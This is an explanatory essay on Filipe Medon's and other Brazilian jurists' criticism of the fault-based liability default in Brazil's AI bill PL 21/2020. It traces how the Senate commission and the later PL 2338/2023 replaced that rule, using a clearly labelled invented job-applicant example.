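# Filipe Medon's criticism of the liability rules in Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020

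## The liability rule in PL 21/2020 and the law it would have changed

PL 21/2020 was a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that set out general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, passed it on 29 September 2021. According to the legislative record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), the Senate shelved it on 10 December 2024 after approving a different AI bill. Most of its ten articles list aims and principles. Item VI of article 6 covered liability for harm caused by AI systems. It made fault the default rule, so an injured person would normally have had to show that a developer or operator had acted negligently or intentionally. A group of jurists criticized the item in an open letter to the Senate in October 2021. The civil-law scholar Filipe Medon also criticized the bill's approach and wanted the law to put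 the compensation of victims first.

Medon holds a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and teaches civil law at FGV's law school in Rio, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's speaker profile. His book *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* (2020) came out the year before the Chamber's vote. It covers self-driving cars and biased algorithms, and its last chapter discusses compulsory insurance and compensation funds as supplements to ordinary lawsuits. Medon later sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the Senate's replacement for the bill.

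### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and sues the company that operates the robot. Under any liability rule, the pedestrian has to prove the injury and that the robot caused it, but the rules differ on what else must be proved.

Under fault-based liability, which Brazilian lawyers call subjective liability, the pedestrian must also prove that the company acted negligently or intentionally, for example by skipping a software update that a careful operator would have installed or by ignoring earlier near misses. If nobody can work out why the robot failed to stop, the claim fails, even though everyone agrees that the robot hit the pedestrian.

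Strict liability (objective liability, in Brazilian usage) removes that third step, so the company pays even if it took every sensible precaution. It can still defend itself on causation, for instance by showing that the pedestrian alone caused the accident.

Under presumed fault, liability still depends on negligence, but the court assumes that the company was negligent unless it proves that it took due care. A company with good records can therefore win a case that it would lose under strict liability. If there is no evidence either way, the company bears the loss, whereas the victim would bear it under ordinary fault-based liability.

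### The law already in force

Brazilian law already provided for liability for AI without an AI statute. Under the general rule in article 927 of the Civil Code of 2002, whoever harms another through an unlawful act must repair the harm. Article 186 defines an unlawful act in terms of voluntary conduct, negligence or imprudence, so the general rule is based on fault.

The sole paragraph of article 927 makes an exception. A person must repair harm regardless of fault in cases that a statute specifies, and also where the activity that the person normally carries on involves, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The article does not list the activities covered by this second part, the risk-activity clause, so a judge decides whether one qualifies. A Brazilian court could therefore already hold the operator of an AI system strictly liable if it found the activity risky enough. Strict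 liability looks much easier to justify for an autonomous forklift than for a spell-checker, and cases between the two are open to argument.

The Consumer Code of 1990 gives consumers stronger protection. Under article 12, manufacturers and importers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and article 14 applies the same rule to service providers. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. Article 14 makes an exception for independent professionals such as doctors, who are liable for their services only if they were at fault.

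Article 17 extends this protection to bystanders by treating every victim of the accident as a consumer. The pedestrian in the example bought nothing, but can still sue the supplier on the same terms as a customer, without proving negligence, if a defect in the robot or the delivery service caused the collision.

Article 37, paragraph 6, of the Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm that their agents cause to third parties. Brazilian courts treat this as strict liability. The public body or company can recover the money from the agent, but only by showing intent or fault.

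Liability therefore already required fault as a general rule in 2021, with broad exceptions. How much PL 21/2020 would have changed the law depends on how it treated those exceptions.

### Article 6, item VI, phrase by phrase

The Chamber of Deputies' official text of the bill (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023) is dated 30 September 2021. Article 6 requires public authorities to follow a list of guidelines when they regulate AI. Item VI, one of these guidelines, concerns "the norms" on the liability of the agents in the chain of development and operation. Read literally, it is therefore a guideline for rule-makers on what kind of liability rules to write. Under article 8, sectoral bodies apply the guidelines, subject to regulations from the federal executive.

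Few people read it so literally. In *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a study of the AI bills then before Congress, Silva, Pita and Costa (2022) treated the item as the standard regime for harm caused by AI systems. Courts would probably have applied it that way, since a judge would hardly have ignored a federal statute that named a preferred rule. Still, the drafting is odd for a provision that was supposed to bring legal certainty.

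Under PL 21/2020, liability norms must by default "be guided by" subjective (fault-based) liability, and the provision does not presume fault. In Brazilian civil procedure the claimant must prove the facts behind the claim, so the victim would have had to prove negligence. A judge may redistribute the burden of proof when proof is excessively difficult for one side, but only case by case, so a victim cannot count on it.

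The default applies "unless the law provides otherwise". This preserves any strict liability rule in another statute, including the Consumer Code's rules on products and services. It is less clear whether it also preserves the Civil Code's risk-activity clause. That clause seems to qualify, because it is a legal provision that dispenses with fault. But PL 21/2020 would have been the later and more specific law. If every risky use of AI went back to strict liability, item VI would have added little to the general fault rule, and judges are reluctant to read a provision as redundant. The bill does not resolve this, and it is the point on which victims had the most to lose.

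Under the bill, liability norms must take into account the "effective participation" of each agent. One firm may collect the data for an AI system, another train the model, a third build the product and a fourth run it. Article 942 of the Civil Code makes those who jointly cause a harm jointly liable, so the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and the firms then divide it among themselves. Considering each firm's part seems fair to the firms, but the effect on victims would have depended on what "take into account" meant. If participation had capped what each firm owed the victim, the victim would have had to pursue all four and absorb the share of any that was insolvent or out of reach abroad. If it had only guided how the firms divided the loss, little would have changed.

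When setting liability rules, rule-makers must also consider the specific harms they want to prevent or remedy. They could therefore write different rules for, say, medicine and advertising, though fault would be the starting point in both.

Under the last phrase of the rule, agents can show that they complied with the applicable norms by making reasonable efforts in line with international standards and "the best market practices". This matters because a negligence case depends on how much care the law expected. Article 4 encourages industry to write codes of conduct and guides to good practice, and lets them serve as indications of compliance. The safety principle in article 5 refers to reasonable means available at the time and to economic viability. A defendant could thus have answered a claim of negligence by showing that it followed its own sector's guide. This would only have been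 an indication of compliance, so a court could still have found the firm careless, but the victim would have had to explain why the guide was not good enough.

The victim would have had to do so with limited information. The transparency principle in article 5 would have let people learn the general criteria behind a system only if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, and subject to trade secret protection.

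### Whom the default would still have governed

Two paragraphs at the end of article 6 take large groups of people out of the fault rule. Under paragraph 3, where the use of an AI system involves consumer relations, the agent is liable for harm to consumers regardless of fault. (The English translation, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), has "regardless of guilt", but the Portuguese word, *culpa*, is the ordinary legal term for fault.) Under the text as passed, Silva and colleagues were therefore mistaken to include consumers among those who would have to prove negligence or intent.

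Paragraph 3, however, makes the agent liable only "within the limit of its effective participation" in the harmful event. It also requires compliance with the Consumer Code, which makes everyone responsible for the harm jointly liable. These two requirements are in tension. A consumer would not have had to prove fault, but might still have recovered only a share of the loss from each firm in the chain.

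Paragraph 4 repeats, almost word for word, the constitutional rule on the liability of public bodies and providers of public services. A person wrongly arrested by the police after a faulty facial-recognition match would have kept a strict-liability claim against the state, which an ordinary statute could not have taken away.

Bystanders would most likely have kept their protection even though paragraph 3 mentions only consumers. The paragraph refers to the Consumer Code, whose article 17 treats bystanders as consumers, and the exception in item VI preserves contrary provisions in other laws.

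That leaves people harmed by a private party outside any consumer relation or public service, where no other statute imposes strict liability. A truck driver hit by a warehouse's autonomous forklift while making a delivery would be in this position when suing the warehouse. So would a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's screening software, although Brazil's data protection law has its own liability provisions, and scholars disagree about whether those require fault. A manufacturer that loses a month's output because of an AI system it bought for its production line would often be in this position too, since businesses that buy equipment for production do not usually count as consumers.

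Some of these people would have had to prove fault with or without PL 21/2020, because the activity that harmed them was not especially risky. The bill risked worsening the position of those who could otherwise have invoked the risk-activity clause, such as the truck driver. This group is smaller than the bill's critics sometimes implied, but it includes people who never chose to deal with the AI system or its operator.

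### The bill's passage through the Chamber

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy for Ceará from the centre-left PDT, introduced the bill on 4 February 2020, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021). The Chamber's science and technology committee held a public hearing, where Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, spoke. The rapporteur, Luisa Canziani of Paraná, then wrote a substitute text, which the deputies approved.

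The bill moved under the urgent procedure, which lets the full house vote without waiting for the committees to finish. Advisers to the Chamber's digital-economy caucus told Silva and colleagues that the caucus was hurrying to get ahead of PL 872/2021, a more restrictive AI bill advancing in the Senate. In Brazil the house where a bill starts makes the final decision on the other house's changes, so whichever chamber passed its bill first could expect to control the final text.

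Canziani presented the report on 29 September, in the same sitting in which the deputies voted on the bill, according to the Chamber's order of proceedings, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021). The Workers' Party (PT) first tried to delay the vote, then withdrew its motions and supported the bill. The left-wing PSOL was the only party to vote against it, objecting that there had been too little discussion and too few hearings, according to the news report Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. The law-firm bulletin TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021) gives the result as 413 to 15. The deputies also rejected two PT amendments that would not have altered the liability rule: one would have required a prior impact study for high-risk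 AI projects, and the other concerned user participation to prevent discrimination.

Supporters mostly defended the bill as a whole. Canziani told the house that the bill took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies. Canziani also said that failing to pass it that day would inhibit investment. The digital-economy caucus wanted rules that would guide the use of AI without halting innovation. Silva and colleagues thought the main concern was what companies call legal certainty.

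Industry defended the liability provisions more directly. Fifteen business and technology associations signed the *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021) of ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, in support of the draft that Canziani had presented on 28 September. They praised the draft for recognising how complex the chain behind an AI product can be, and for making each agent answer according to its activities and within the limit of its participation, while leaving the law on consumers and the state in place. They also argued that Brazil's existing institutions protected individual rights well enough without a new authority or AI-specific sanctions. These arguments support dividing responsibility among firms, but they give no reason why a victim should have to prove fault, since a legislature can divide a loss among several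 firms just as well under strict liability.

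## The case against a fault-based default, and the replies

On 27 October 2021, four weeks after the Chamber's vote, a group of jurists criticized item VI in an open letter to the Senate. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, reports that the signatories thought the fault default would put victims' right to seek compensation at risk. They expected that fault would be practically impossible to prove anywhere in the chain of development and operation, so nobody would be held liable for the harm. Gastaldo does not say whether Medon signed the letter, so it is not evidence of his views.

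A second group of jurists took the opposite side in an article on the legal news site Consultor Jurídico (ConJur) on 22 February 2022. They argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in AI or use it.

### Medon's position in May 2022

Medon spoke about liability for AI at a Senate hearing on 13 May 2022, as a member of the commission of jurists and co-moderator of its panel on the subject. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Medon said the guiding aim should be to compensate victims in full, calling this the main purpose of liability rules today and a constitutional requirement. Medon said that scientific, technological and economic development was "necessary and healthy" and also had to be considered, and that different kinds of AI carry different risks and so need different legal solutions. Medon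 also asked whether Brazil really needed to legislate on liability for AI.

Medon did not mention item VI in his opening remarks as moderator, where detailed criticism would not be expected, but the remarks are hard to reconcile with it. A legislature that put the compensation of victims first would not normally choose the rule under which the fewest of them recover. A single default also conflicts with his view that different systems need different solutions, though that view counts equally against strict liability for all AI, which Medon did not propose at the hearing.

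The argument from full compensation is incomplete. In Brazilian law, the principle mainly concerns the amount of compensation, which under article 944 of the Civil Code depends on the extent of the harm. A fault-based system can satisfy that, since a victim who proves negligence recovers the whole loss. The principle counts against fault only if it means, more broadly, that the law should compensate as many victims as possible. Medon seems to have had this broader meaning in mind. It is harder to show that the Constitution requires it, because the Civil Code's general rule still requires fault and lawyers do not usually regard that rule as unconstitutional.

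Medon was interested in differentiated rules before the hearing. Anderson Schreiber, the UERJ professor who supervised Medon's 2020 book, told the panel that they had kept running into the same difficulty while working on it. In a crash involving a self-driving car, he said, the appropriate liability rule depended on how much control the driver had and on whether the victim was that driver, someone in another car or a pedestrian.

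Medon had also taken the case for innovation seriously before the bill existed. In *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias*, an article that a law journal accepted in November 2019, Teffé and Medon wrote that the prospect of liability can encourage safer and clearer technology, but can also harm society as a whole by slowing innovation and the adoption of new technology. They wanted the law to balance these effects.

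### Why fault is hard to prove

A negligence claim depends on what people did or failed to do. When an AI system causes harm, those people may work for firms the victim has no direct dealings with, and the victim often sees only the result. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision, let alone who trained it or on what data. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, told the Senate panel that fault-based liability would put too heavy a burden on victims, who would have to identify negligent conduct even though the system's opacity might hide the reasons for its output.

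One of Gastaldo's examples shows how serious this problem can be even with ordinary software. In 1999 the British Post Office bought Horizon, an accounting program made by Fujitsu, for its 13,000 branches. The screen sometimes froze while a branch operator was entering a payment. If the operator pressed enter again, the program recorded each press as another payment received, so the accounts showed money the branch had never taken. The operators knew their figures were wrong but could not inspect the system that produced them. Courts convicted more than 900 operators of offences such as theft and fraud, and by Gastaldo's account the defect took 16 years to come to light.

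Proving negligence requires less understanding of the software than it may seem, because much carelessness leaves evidence outside the model. For example, a company may never have tested its screening tool for bias, or may have ignored complaints about it. A job applicant could prove negligence from a missing test report without knowing how the model weighs a CV. But the applicant would need the company's records, which the company has good reason to withhold. A long supply chain makes this harder, because the firm that the applicant sues may not hold the relevant records.

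Courts can help victims by shifting the burden of proof in particular cases or by inferring carelessness from the circumstances. According to the civil-law scholar Carlos Roberto Gonçalves, whom Gastaldo quotes, Brazilian courts first helped accident victims in this way, viewing their proof of fault favorably long before statutes stopped requiring it. The letter's claim that fault would be practically impossible to prove is therefore too strong. The scholar Rafael Dresch, whom Gastaldo also quotes, wrote that a fault rule makes compensation unviable or "at least" significantly harder to get, and the second claim is easier to defend.

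### An invented example: the rejected job applicant

Even when fault can be proved, a fault rule leaves the loss with the victim if proving it costs more than the claim is worth. Suppose a biased screening system rejects a job applicant, who loses R$50,000 in earnings as a result. In the invented figures below, the applicant pays the costs of proof whether or not the claim succeeds, and recovers the whole R$50,000 if it does.

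| Liability rule | Chance of winning | Cost of proof | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | 20% | R$30,000 | minus R$20,000 |
| Presumed fault | 60% | R$10,000 | plus R$20,000 |
| Strict liability | 80% | R$10,000 | plus R$30,000 |

The expected result of suing is the R$50,000 multiplied by the chance of winning, minus the cost of proof. Under fault-based liability, the claim is worth R$10,000 and costs R$30,000 to bring, so a sensible applicant does not sue, even though the software was biased. With the same chance and costs, suing would make sense only for a loss above R$150,000. A fault rule therefore does the most damage to people with modest losses, and a biased system could cause many such losses without anyone suing.

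Most of the improvement comes from moving the burden of proof. Replacing fault-based liability with presumed fault adds R$40,000 to the expected result, and moving from there to strict liability adds only another R$10,000. Different figures would change the split, but the reason for the gap would still apply. If the problem is that the company holds the evidence, requiring the company to produce it solves much of the problem. To justify strict liability, critics need a further argument for making a company pay even after it has shown that it took care. They usually argue that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs.

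The example leaves out several things that could help the applicant. Brazilian courts can waive court costs and experts' fees for people who cannot afford them, and a winning claimant can recover costs from the other side, though a losing one may have to pay the other side's lawyers. The data protection law also expressly allows judges to shift the burden of proof in favor of people whose data a company has processed, which would bring the applicant's prospects closer to those under presumed fault. If ten applicants acted together and shared the R$30,000 cost of proof, each would expect to gain R$7,000 even under the fault rule. However, some of this help depends on a judge's discretion, and sharing the cost depends on finding other victims.

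Strict liability would not solve every problem of proof either, so the table gives the applicant an 80% chance rather than certainty. The applicant must still show that the software caused the rejection, and opacity can hide causes as easily as carelessness. Mulholland thought causation the hardest element to prove in AI cases. It is also uncertain whether a machine-learning system's autonomous behaviour counts as a product defect under the Consumer Code, a question Medon raised at the hearing. Medon asked whether the harm itself might create a presumption of defect, an idea Medon attributed to David Vladeck of Georgetown University. Without such a presumption, a supplier could argue that a system that learned to do something harmful was working as designed and so had no defect.

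Some critics of the bill rejected the choice between two general rules. Fernandes (2022), in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, a submission to the commission, welcomed the opposition to the fault rule but thought the contrast between fault and strict liability was itself mistaken. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, proposed rules that vary with the type of AI and its degree of autonomy, which is close to what Medon said at the hearing.

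### Whether the default reversed Brazilian law

Critics also objected that item VI went against Brazilian law's movement towards strict liability. Gastaldo traces that movement back to a 1912 decree under which passengers injured in railway accidents did not have to prove that the company was at fault. Congress made similar rules for nuclear accidents in 1977 and for aviation in 1986, before the Constitution, the Consumer Code and the Civil Code extended strict liability much further. In each case a new technology or a growing industry was injuring people who could not find out what had gone wrong. On this view AI is the next such technology, and Gastaldo calls a return to fault-based liability an unjustifiable step backwards.

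In *Consulta Pública*, a letter to the commission, Schreiber (2022) argued that if Brazilian law preferred any liability rule for AI, it would be strict liability, given the Civil Code's rule on risky activities and the Consumer Code's rule on accidents. Preferring fault, Schreiber wrote, would open a "fracture" in the legal system. Schreiber also found the bill inconsistent because it refers repeatedly to the concrete risks of AI but chooses fault-based liability, which Brazilian law replaces with strict liability for risky activities.

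The historical argument supports strict liability for dangerous uses of AI, but gives little reason to extend it to harmless ones. Congress singled out activities whose dangers were plain, such as running a railway or a nuclear plant, rather than applying strict liability to every new technology. "AI" covers film recommendations as well as forklifts, and Schreiber himself argued that one liability regime for all of it would be like one regime for every use of medicine. The history does show why it was wrong to put the dangerous uses under the same fault-based default as the rest.

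### The innovation objection

The ConJur signatories' objection about investment came up repeatedly in the debate. Eduarda Chacon Rosas gave a fuller version in 2024. In Gastaldo's summary, she argues that strict liability obstructs research, delays useful systems in health, education and public safety, and makes Brazil less competitive than countries with looser rules. She also argues that it favours large companies, because start-ups find it harder to adapt.

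Strict liability does make careful companies pay for accidents that happen despite their care, so some uses of AI stop being profitable. But the same losses occur under a fault rule, and the injured person bears them. José de Aguiar Dias, a leading Brazilian writer on liability whom Gastaldo quotes, thought that making victims bear such losses amounted to falsifying the company's accounts.

The objection therefore also depends on AI benefiting the public by more than companies can charge for it, so that everyone loses when companies hold back. That is plausible for a system that detects cancer early, but much less plausible for one that sorts job applications.

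Gastaldo replies that companies already manage strict liability by estimating how many accidents their products will cause and spreading the cost across their customers through prices. Gastaldo points to aviation, where the 1999 Montreal Convention made airlines strictly liable for the death or injury of passengers. The industry kept growing, and in 2023 it had 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with a ten-year average of 0.20. Mulholland similarly pointed out that strict liability under the Consumer Code did not end the development of new products, despite predictions in 1990 that it would.

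Both examples show that an industry can grow under strict liability, but not how fast it would have grown without it. Aviation is also only a partial example of strict liability, because the convention makes airlines strictly liable only up to a fixed sum per passenger. Above that sum, fault is presumed, and an airline can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent.

Pricing a risk also requires estimating it. Teffé and Medon thought that there was not enough data, experience or imagination to predict the effects of a given robot or AI system. Gastaldo cites them approvingly to argue against hasty legislation, but their point also weakens Gastaldo's own reply on pricing. The first company to sell a new kind of diagnostic software does not have the decades of accident statistics that an airline can draw on. This uncertainty is a burden for a small company, but that does not mean patients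 should bear it, since they know even less about the risk and cannot spread it across thousands of customers.

The commission of jurists also received a narrower version of the objection, that strict liability for the invention and development of new systems would put innovation at risk at a stage when the law should encourage tests and experiments. This is not very convincing, because no liability arises until somebody suffers harm, and a system that never leaves the laboratory harms few outsiders. The objection matters mainly for trials among the public, such as testing a self-driving car on an ordinary street. The people at risk there have not agreed to take part in the experiment, so it is hard to argue that they should bear the losses.

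### Insurance and compensation funds

Medon's book discusses compulsory insurance and compensation funds as supplements to lawsuits. Both could ease the conflict between compensation and innovation. Insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a regular premium, and the victim still gets paid if the company goes bankrupt. A fund can pay victims when nobody can identify the responsible company or when no insurance covers the harm. Faria's dissertation, *Civil Liability in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), supervised by Mulholland, added a third option, in which a company sets aside assets. Faria wanted these arrangements to secure compensation for victims while reducing the risk to companies.

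At the hearing, Medon asked the panel whether insurance and funds would be suitable and what problems they might cause. Schreiber had favoured the idea for years but thought it needed detailed rules, such as who would pay into a fund and who would run it. Insurers have the same shortage of accident data as companies, so premiums for new systems could be high at first.

The liability rule would still have mattered if insurance had been compulsory, because ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally liable. If the law had required every user of screening software to buy such a policy but kept the fault default, a rejected applicant would still have had to prove negligence before the insurer owed anything. A fund that pays without proof of fault would avoid this problem, as would insurance that pays the victim directly. Compulsory liability insurance therefore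 works best alongside strict liability or presumed fault.

### How much the exceptions change

The bill's exceptions for consumers and public bodies count against the open letter's prediction that nobody would answer for harm. Gastaldo applies existing Brazilian law to a series of real cases, including wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, fatal crashes of Tesla cars on autopilot, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Gastaldo concludes that the law would already give the victims a claim without proof of fault in every case, so Brazil does not urgently need new liability rules. Most of these victims would have kept their claims under PL 21/2020 as well, because of its exceptions.

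The letter's warning holds for people like the truck driver hit by a forklift, who would have had to rely on the risk-activity clause. But the bill might have taken less from them than it seems. Mulholland told the panel that scholars had developed the clause extensively but that courts had rarely applied it. If so, Gastaldo is too confident that existing law protects everyone, and the critics were defending a protection that victims seldom received. The clause was still worth defending because it lets judges respond when a new technology turns out to be dangerous, whereas item VI would have directed them to start from fault.

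The exceptions also weaken the innovation argument. The fault default could have encouraged investment only in uses the exceptions did not cover, such as hiring software or machines that work among other firms' employees. Any saving for companies would have come largely from claims that victims could no longer win, so defenders of item VI could not easily argue that it would greatly help innovation while doing victims very little harm.

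## How the Senate replaced the rule

In February 2022 the Senate joined PL 21/2020 to two Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, so that one text could replace all three. On 17 February the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of jurists to draft it. The commission started work on 30 March under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. Its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, who teaches civil law in Brasília. The commission's *Relatório Final* (Senado Federal, 2022) lists Medon among the 18 members. The jurists had 120 days, later extended by another 120, and submitted their draft on 6 December 2022.

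### The hearing of 13 May 2022

Medon moderated the panel on liability with fellow commission member Danilo Doneda. According to the Senate's verbatim record, *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), all four invited speakers rejected fault-based liability as the default rule, though for different reasons.

Schreiber thought a statutory preference for fault made no sense, even as a matter of drafting. He said a later statute would have to turn the preference into a rule, which would make the first provision unnecessary. As in his letter to the commission, he argued that existing law leans towards strict liability. He also objected to any single rule for AI, because people use AI as a tool in particular activities, and the right rule depends on the activity. The Consumer Code already treats a company and an independent professional differently, even when both use the same technique.

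Mulholland favored strict liability as the general rule, allowing exceptions based on fault. She argued that AI ordinarily creates risks and that the harm tends to be collective, since a system built on bad data can discriminate against many people at once. She also described the graded scheme under discussion in Europe: strict liability for high risks, presumed fault for medium ones and ordinary fault for minimal ones. She found the scheme interesting but premature for Brazil.

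Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, began with the term "subjective liability." He said that some scholars base it on fault and others on the breach of a duty, and that fault may have to be proved or may be presumed. So a rule meant to bring legal certainty relied on a term whose meaning was disputed.

He also pointed out that the Civil Code has other forms of strict liability besides the risk-activity clause. Employers, for example, are liable for harm their employees cause, even if they chose and supervised them carefully. Rosenvald thought courts could hold a hospital liable for its surgical robot in the same way. He also preferred strict liability because a victim who cannot tell whether the designer, the trainer or the seller made the mistake can collect from any of them. The firms can then argue about fault among themselves.

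Rosenvald expected suppliers to argue that a robot had caused harm while working perfectly and so had no defect. He proposed setting design duties in advance, such as an emergency shutdown and software updates for as long as the product is on the market, and treating any breach as a defect. He also wanted the law to reward companies that took exceptional care, even under strict liability.

Gisela Sampaio, a UERJ professor and practicing lawyer, compared a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends treatments to a doctor. If she had to choose one rule for the companies behind both, she would choose strict liability. But the same rule could not cover both the car's owner and the doctor. Brazilian courts already hold owners liable when a borrower drives their car negligently, so she expected them to be strict with the owner of a self-driving car too. The doctor would come under the Consumer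 Code's exception for independent professionals and would be liable only if at fault, but could not avoid that liability by blaming the app.

Sampaio also doubted that fault was still the rule in practice. She said Brazilian courts surely hear more strict liability cases than fault cases because of the Consumer Code. She gave no count, but if she is right, the Chamber made fault the default even though fault claims are now less common.

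Doneda then asked whether the bill should deal with liability at all. Schreiber said it should not, because rules specific enough to be useful would overwhelm the rest of the bill. Mulholland said including liability rules would be harmful and thought existing law was mature enough. Sampaio called including them reckless and said that specialists in other fields tend to write bad liability rules into their own statutes. She said Rosenvald agreed, although he was open to a regularly updated list of high-risk activities alongside the Civil Code. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, treated the question as settled and asked what else the bill could do about harm.

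Fernandes, who founded a technology-law institute in Recife, disputed that answer in a submission that reached the commission 18 days later. He thought that saying nothing would waste a chance to tell courts which rule to apply. He instead proposed "transubjective" liability, a term he took from the jurist Pontes de Miranda. A company would be liable for harm from a badly built algorithm or training dataset unless it proved a defense that the statute allowed.

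Fernandes presented this as a middle way because he defined strict liability very narrowly, as a regime with no defenses except those the law expressly grants. Most Brazilian lawyers call the Consumer Code's regime strict even though it gives suppliers several defenses. Much of his disagreement with the panel was therefore about terminology. The substantive difference was that he wanted an express rule in the bill.

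### The commission's draft

The commission followed the panel in dropping the fault default, but wrote a liability chapter anyway. Under article 27 of its draft, a supplier or operator whose AI system causes harm must repair it in full, however autonomous the system is. The rest depends on the system's risk:

- For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict.
- For all other systems, the law presumes fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favor.

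The draft bans most excessive-risk systems, such as those that exploit a person's age or disability to induce dangerous behavior. Article 17 lists high-risk systems by purpose, including credit scoring, medical uses, recruitment, and autonomous vehicles that could injure people. The truck driver hit by a warehouse forklift would have had a good argument for strict liability under the autonomous vehicle category, without having to persuade a judge to apply the risk-activity clause.

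Under Article 28, a company avoids liability if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It also avoids liability if it proves that the harm came solely from the victim or a third party, or from an external fortuitous event. In Brazilian law, this means something unforeseeable and unconnected with the business, such as a lightning strike. A model's unexpected behavior is unlikely to qualify, so the draft mostly rules out the argument that Rosenvald expected suppliers to make. Where fault is only presumed, a company can also avoid liability by showing that it took due care.

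Following industry practice counts for much less under the commission's draft than it did under PL 21/2020. The regulator may treat adherence to a code of good practice as a sign of good faith when setting penalties, but the liability chapter does not mention it. Companies also remain liable to third parties for harm during supervised trials of new systems.

One weakness of the commission's draft is that suppliers make the first assessment of their systems' risk, and a low rating would benefit them in court as well as with the regulator. The regulator can reclassify a system, and a judge could presumably disagree with the supplier too, since article 27 refers to the system's risk rather than to the supplier's rating. Another weakness is that the draft would have presumed fault even for film recommendations and spell-checkers, which nobody at the hearing had called dangerous and for which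 the Civil Code normally requires proof of fault.

The commission's text makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable "to the extent of their participation" in the harm. This phrase, kept from the Chamber's approach, is the more serious problem for victims. It is hard to reconcile with the duty to repair the harm in full and, as in PL 21/2020, a court could read it as a cap on what each firm owes the victim. Consumers would have been better protected, because article 29 keeps the Consumer Code in force for them.

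### Medon's part in the draft

Medon's questions to the panel came close to the design that the commission adopted seven months later. He asked whether grading liability by risk would fit Brazilian law, whether two levels would be enough, and whether the law should list high-risk activities in advance, as in European proposals. The commission's draft has two main levels of liability and such a list. Its duty of full repair also matches the aim he stated when he opened the hearing.

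That is weak evidence of influence, because a moderator's questions are not proposals, and Mulholland and Rosenvald discussed the same European model in their answers. Full compensation is a standard principle of Brazilian law, so any of the civil lawyers on the commission could have added it. The covering letter describes the draft as the collective work of 18 members and does not name an author for the liability chapter.

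Two of the speakers also cited Medon. Rosenvald cited him for the point that the right rule depends on the type of AI and how autonomous it is, and Sampaio listed him among the scholars who thought a single rule for every use of AI reckless. Both accounts fit Medon's own statement that different systems need different solutions, but neither shows that he devised the two-level scheme.

### The text the Senate passed

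Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, with the liability chapter unchanged. A temporary Senate committee then held 14 more hearings with 83 speakers, and its rapporteur produced four versions of the bill, according to Pacheco's preface to *Inteligência Artificial*, a collection edited by Bioni, Alves and colleagues (2026). The bill received almost 200 amendments, and the committee approved it without a recorded vote after the parties reached an agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024.

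By then three articles had replaced the two-level scheme. Mulholland (2026) quotes them in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. Article 35 leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Code, and Article 36 leaves other harm under the Civil Code and special legislation. Article 37 deals with the burden of proof.

Under article 36, fault is again the starting point for people harmed outside a consumer relation. Unlike PL 21/2020, however, the Senate's text contains no instruction for rule-makers to prefer fault, and it keeps the risk-activity clause alongside the general rule. To choose between them, a judge must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the law already has a special regime for that kind of defendant. A high-risk classification would therefore help a victim argue for strict liability but would not guarantee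 it.

The Senate's liability articles also drop the references to each agent's participation, so the Civil Code's rule of joint liability still applies. On this point, which a comparison based only on fault can easily miss, a victim could be better off under the Senate's text than under the commission's draft.

Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof in either of two situations. The first is when the victim is *hipossuficiente*, meaning at a serious disadvantage against the other side, for instance in money or technical knowledge. The second is when the way the system works makes it excessively burdensome for the victim to prove the requirements of liability. Brazilian judges could already shift the burden in some cases, but under Article 37 they must do so once they find that either condition is met. The commission's presumption covered only fault, while Article 37 covers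 "the requirements" of liability in general, so a judge could require a company to prove that its system did not cause the harm.

The drawback of article 37 is that victims cannot know before suing whether they will have to prove negligence. Under the commission's draft, they would have known that they did not. Now they have to persuade a judge that they are disadvantaged or that the system is too opaque, and a lawyer deciding whether to take a small claim has to guess whether the judge will agree.

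### The rejected job applicant under each text

| Text | Rule for a claim over biased screening | Who proves negligence or due care |
|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | Fault-based liability | The applicant proves negligence |
| Commission's draft and PL 2338/2023 as introduced | Strict liability | Neither side |
| Senate's text of December 2024 | Fault-based liability, unless the judge applies the risk-activity clause | The applicant, unless the judge reverses the burden |

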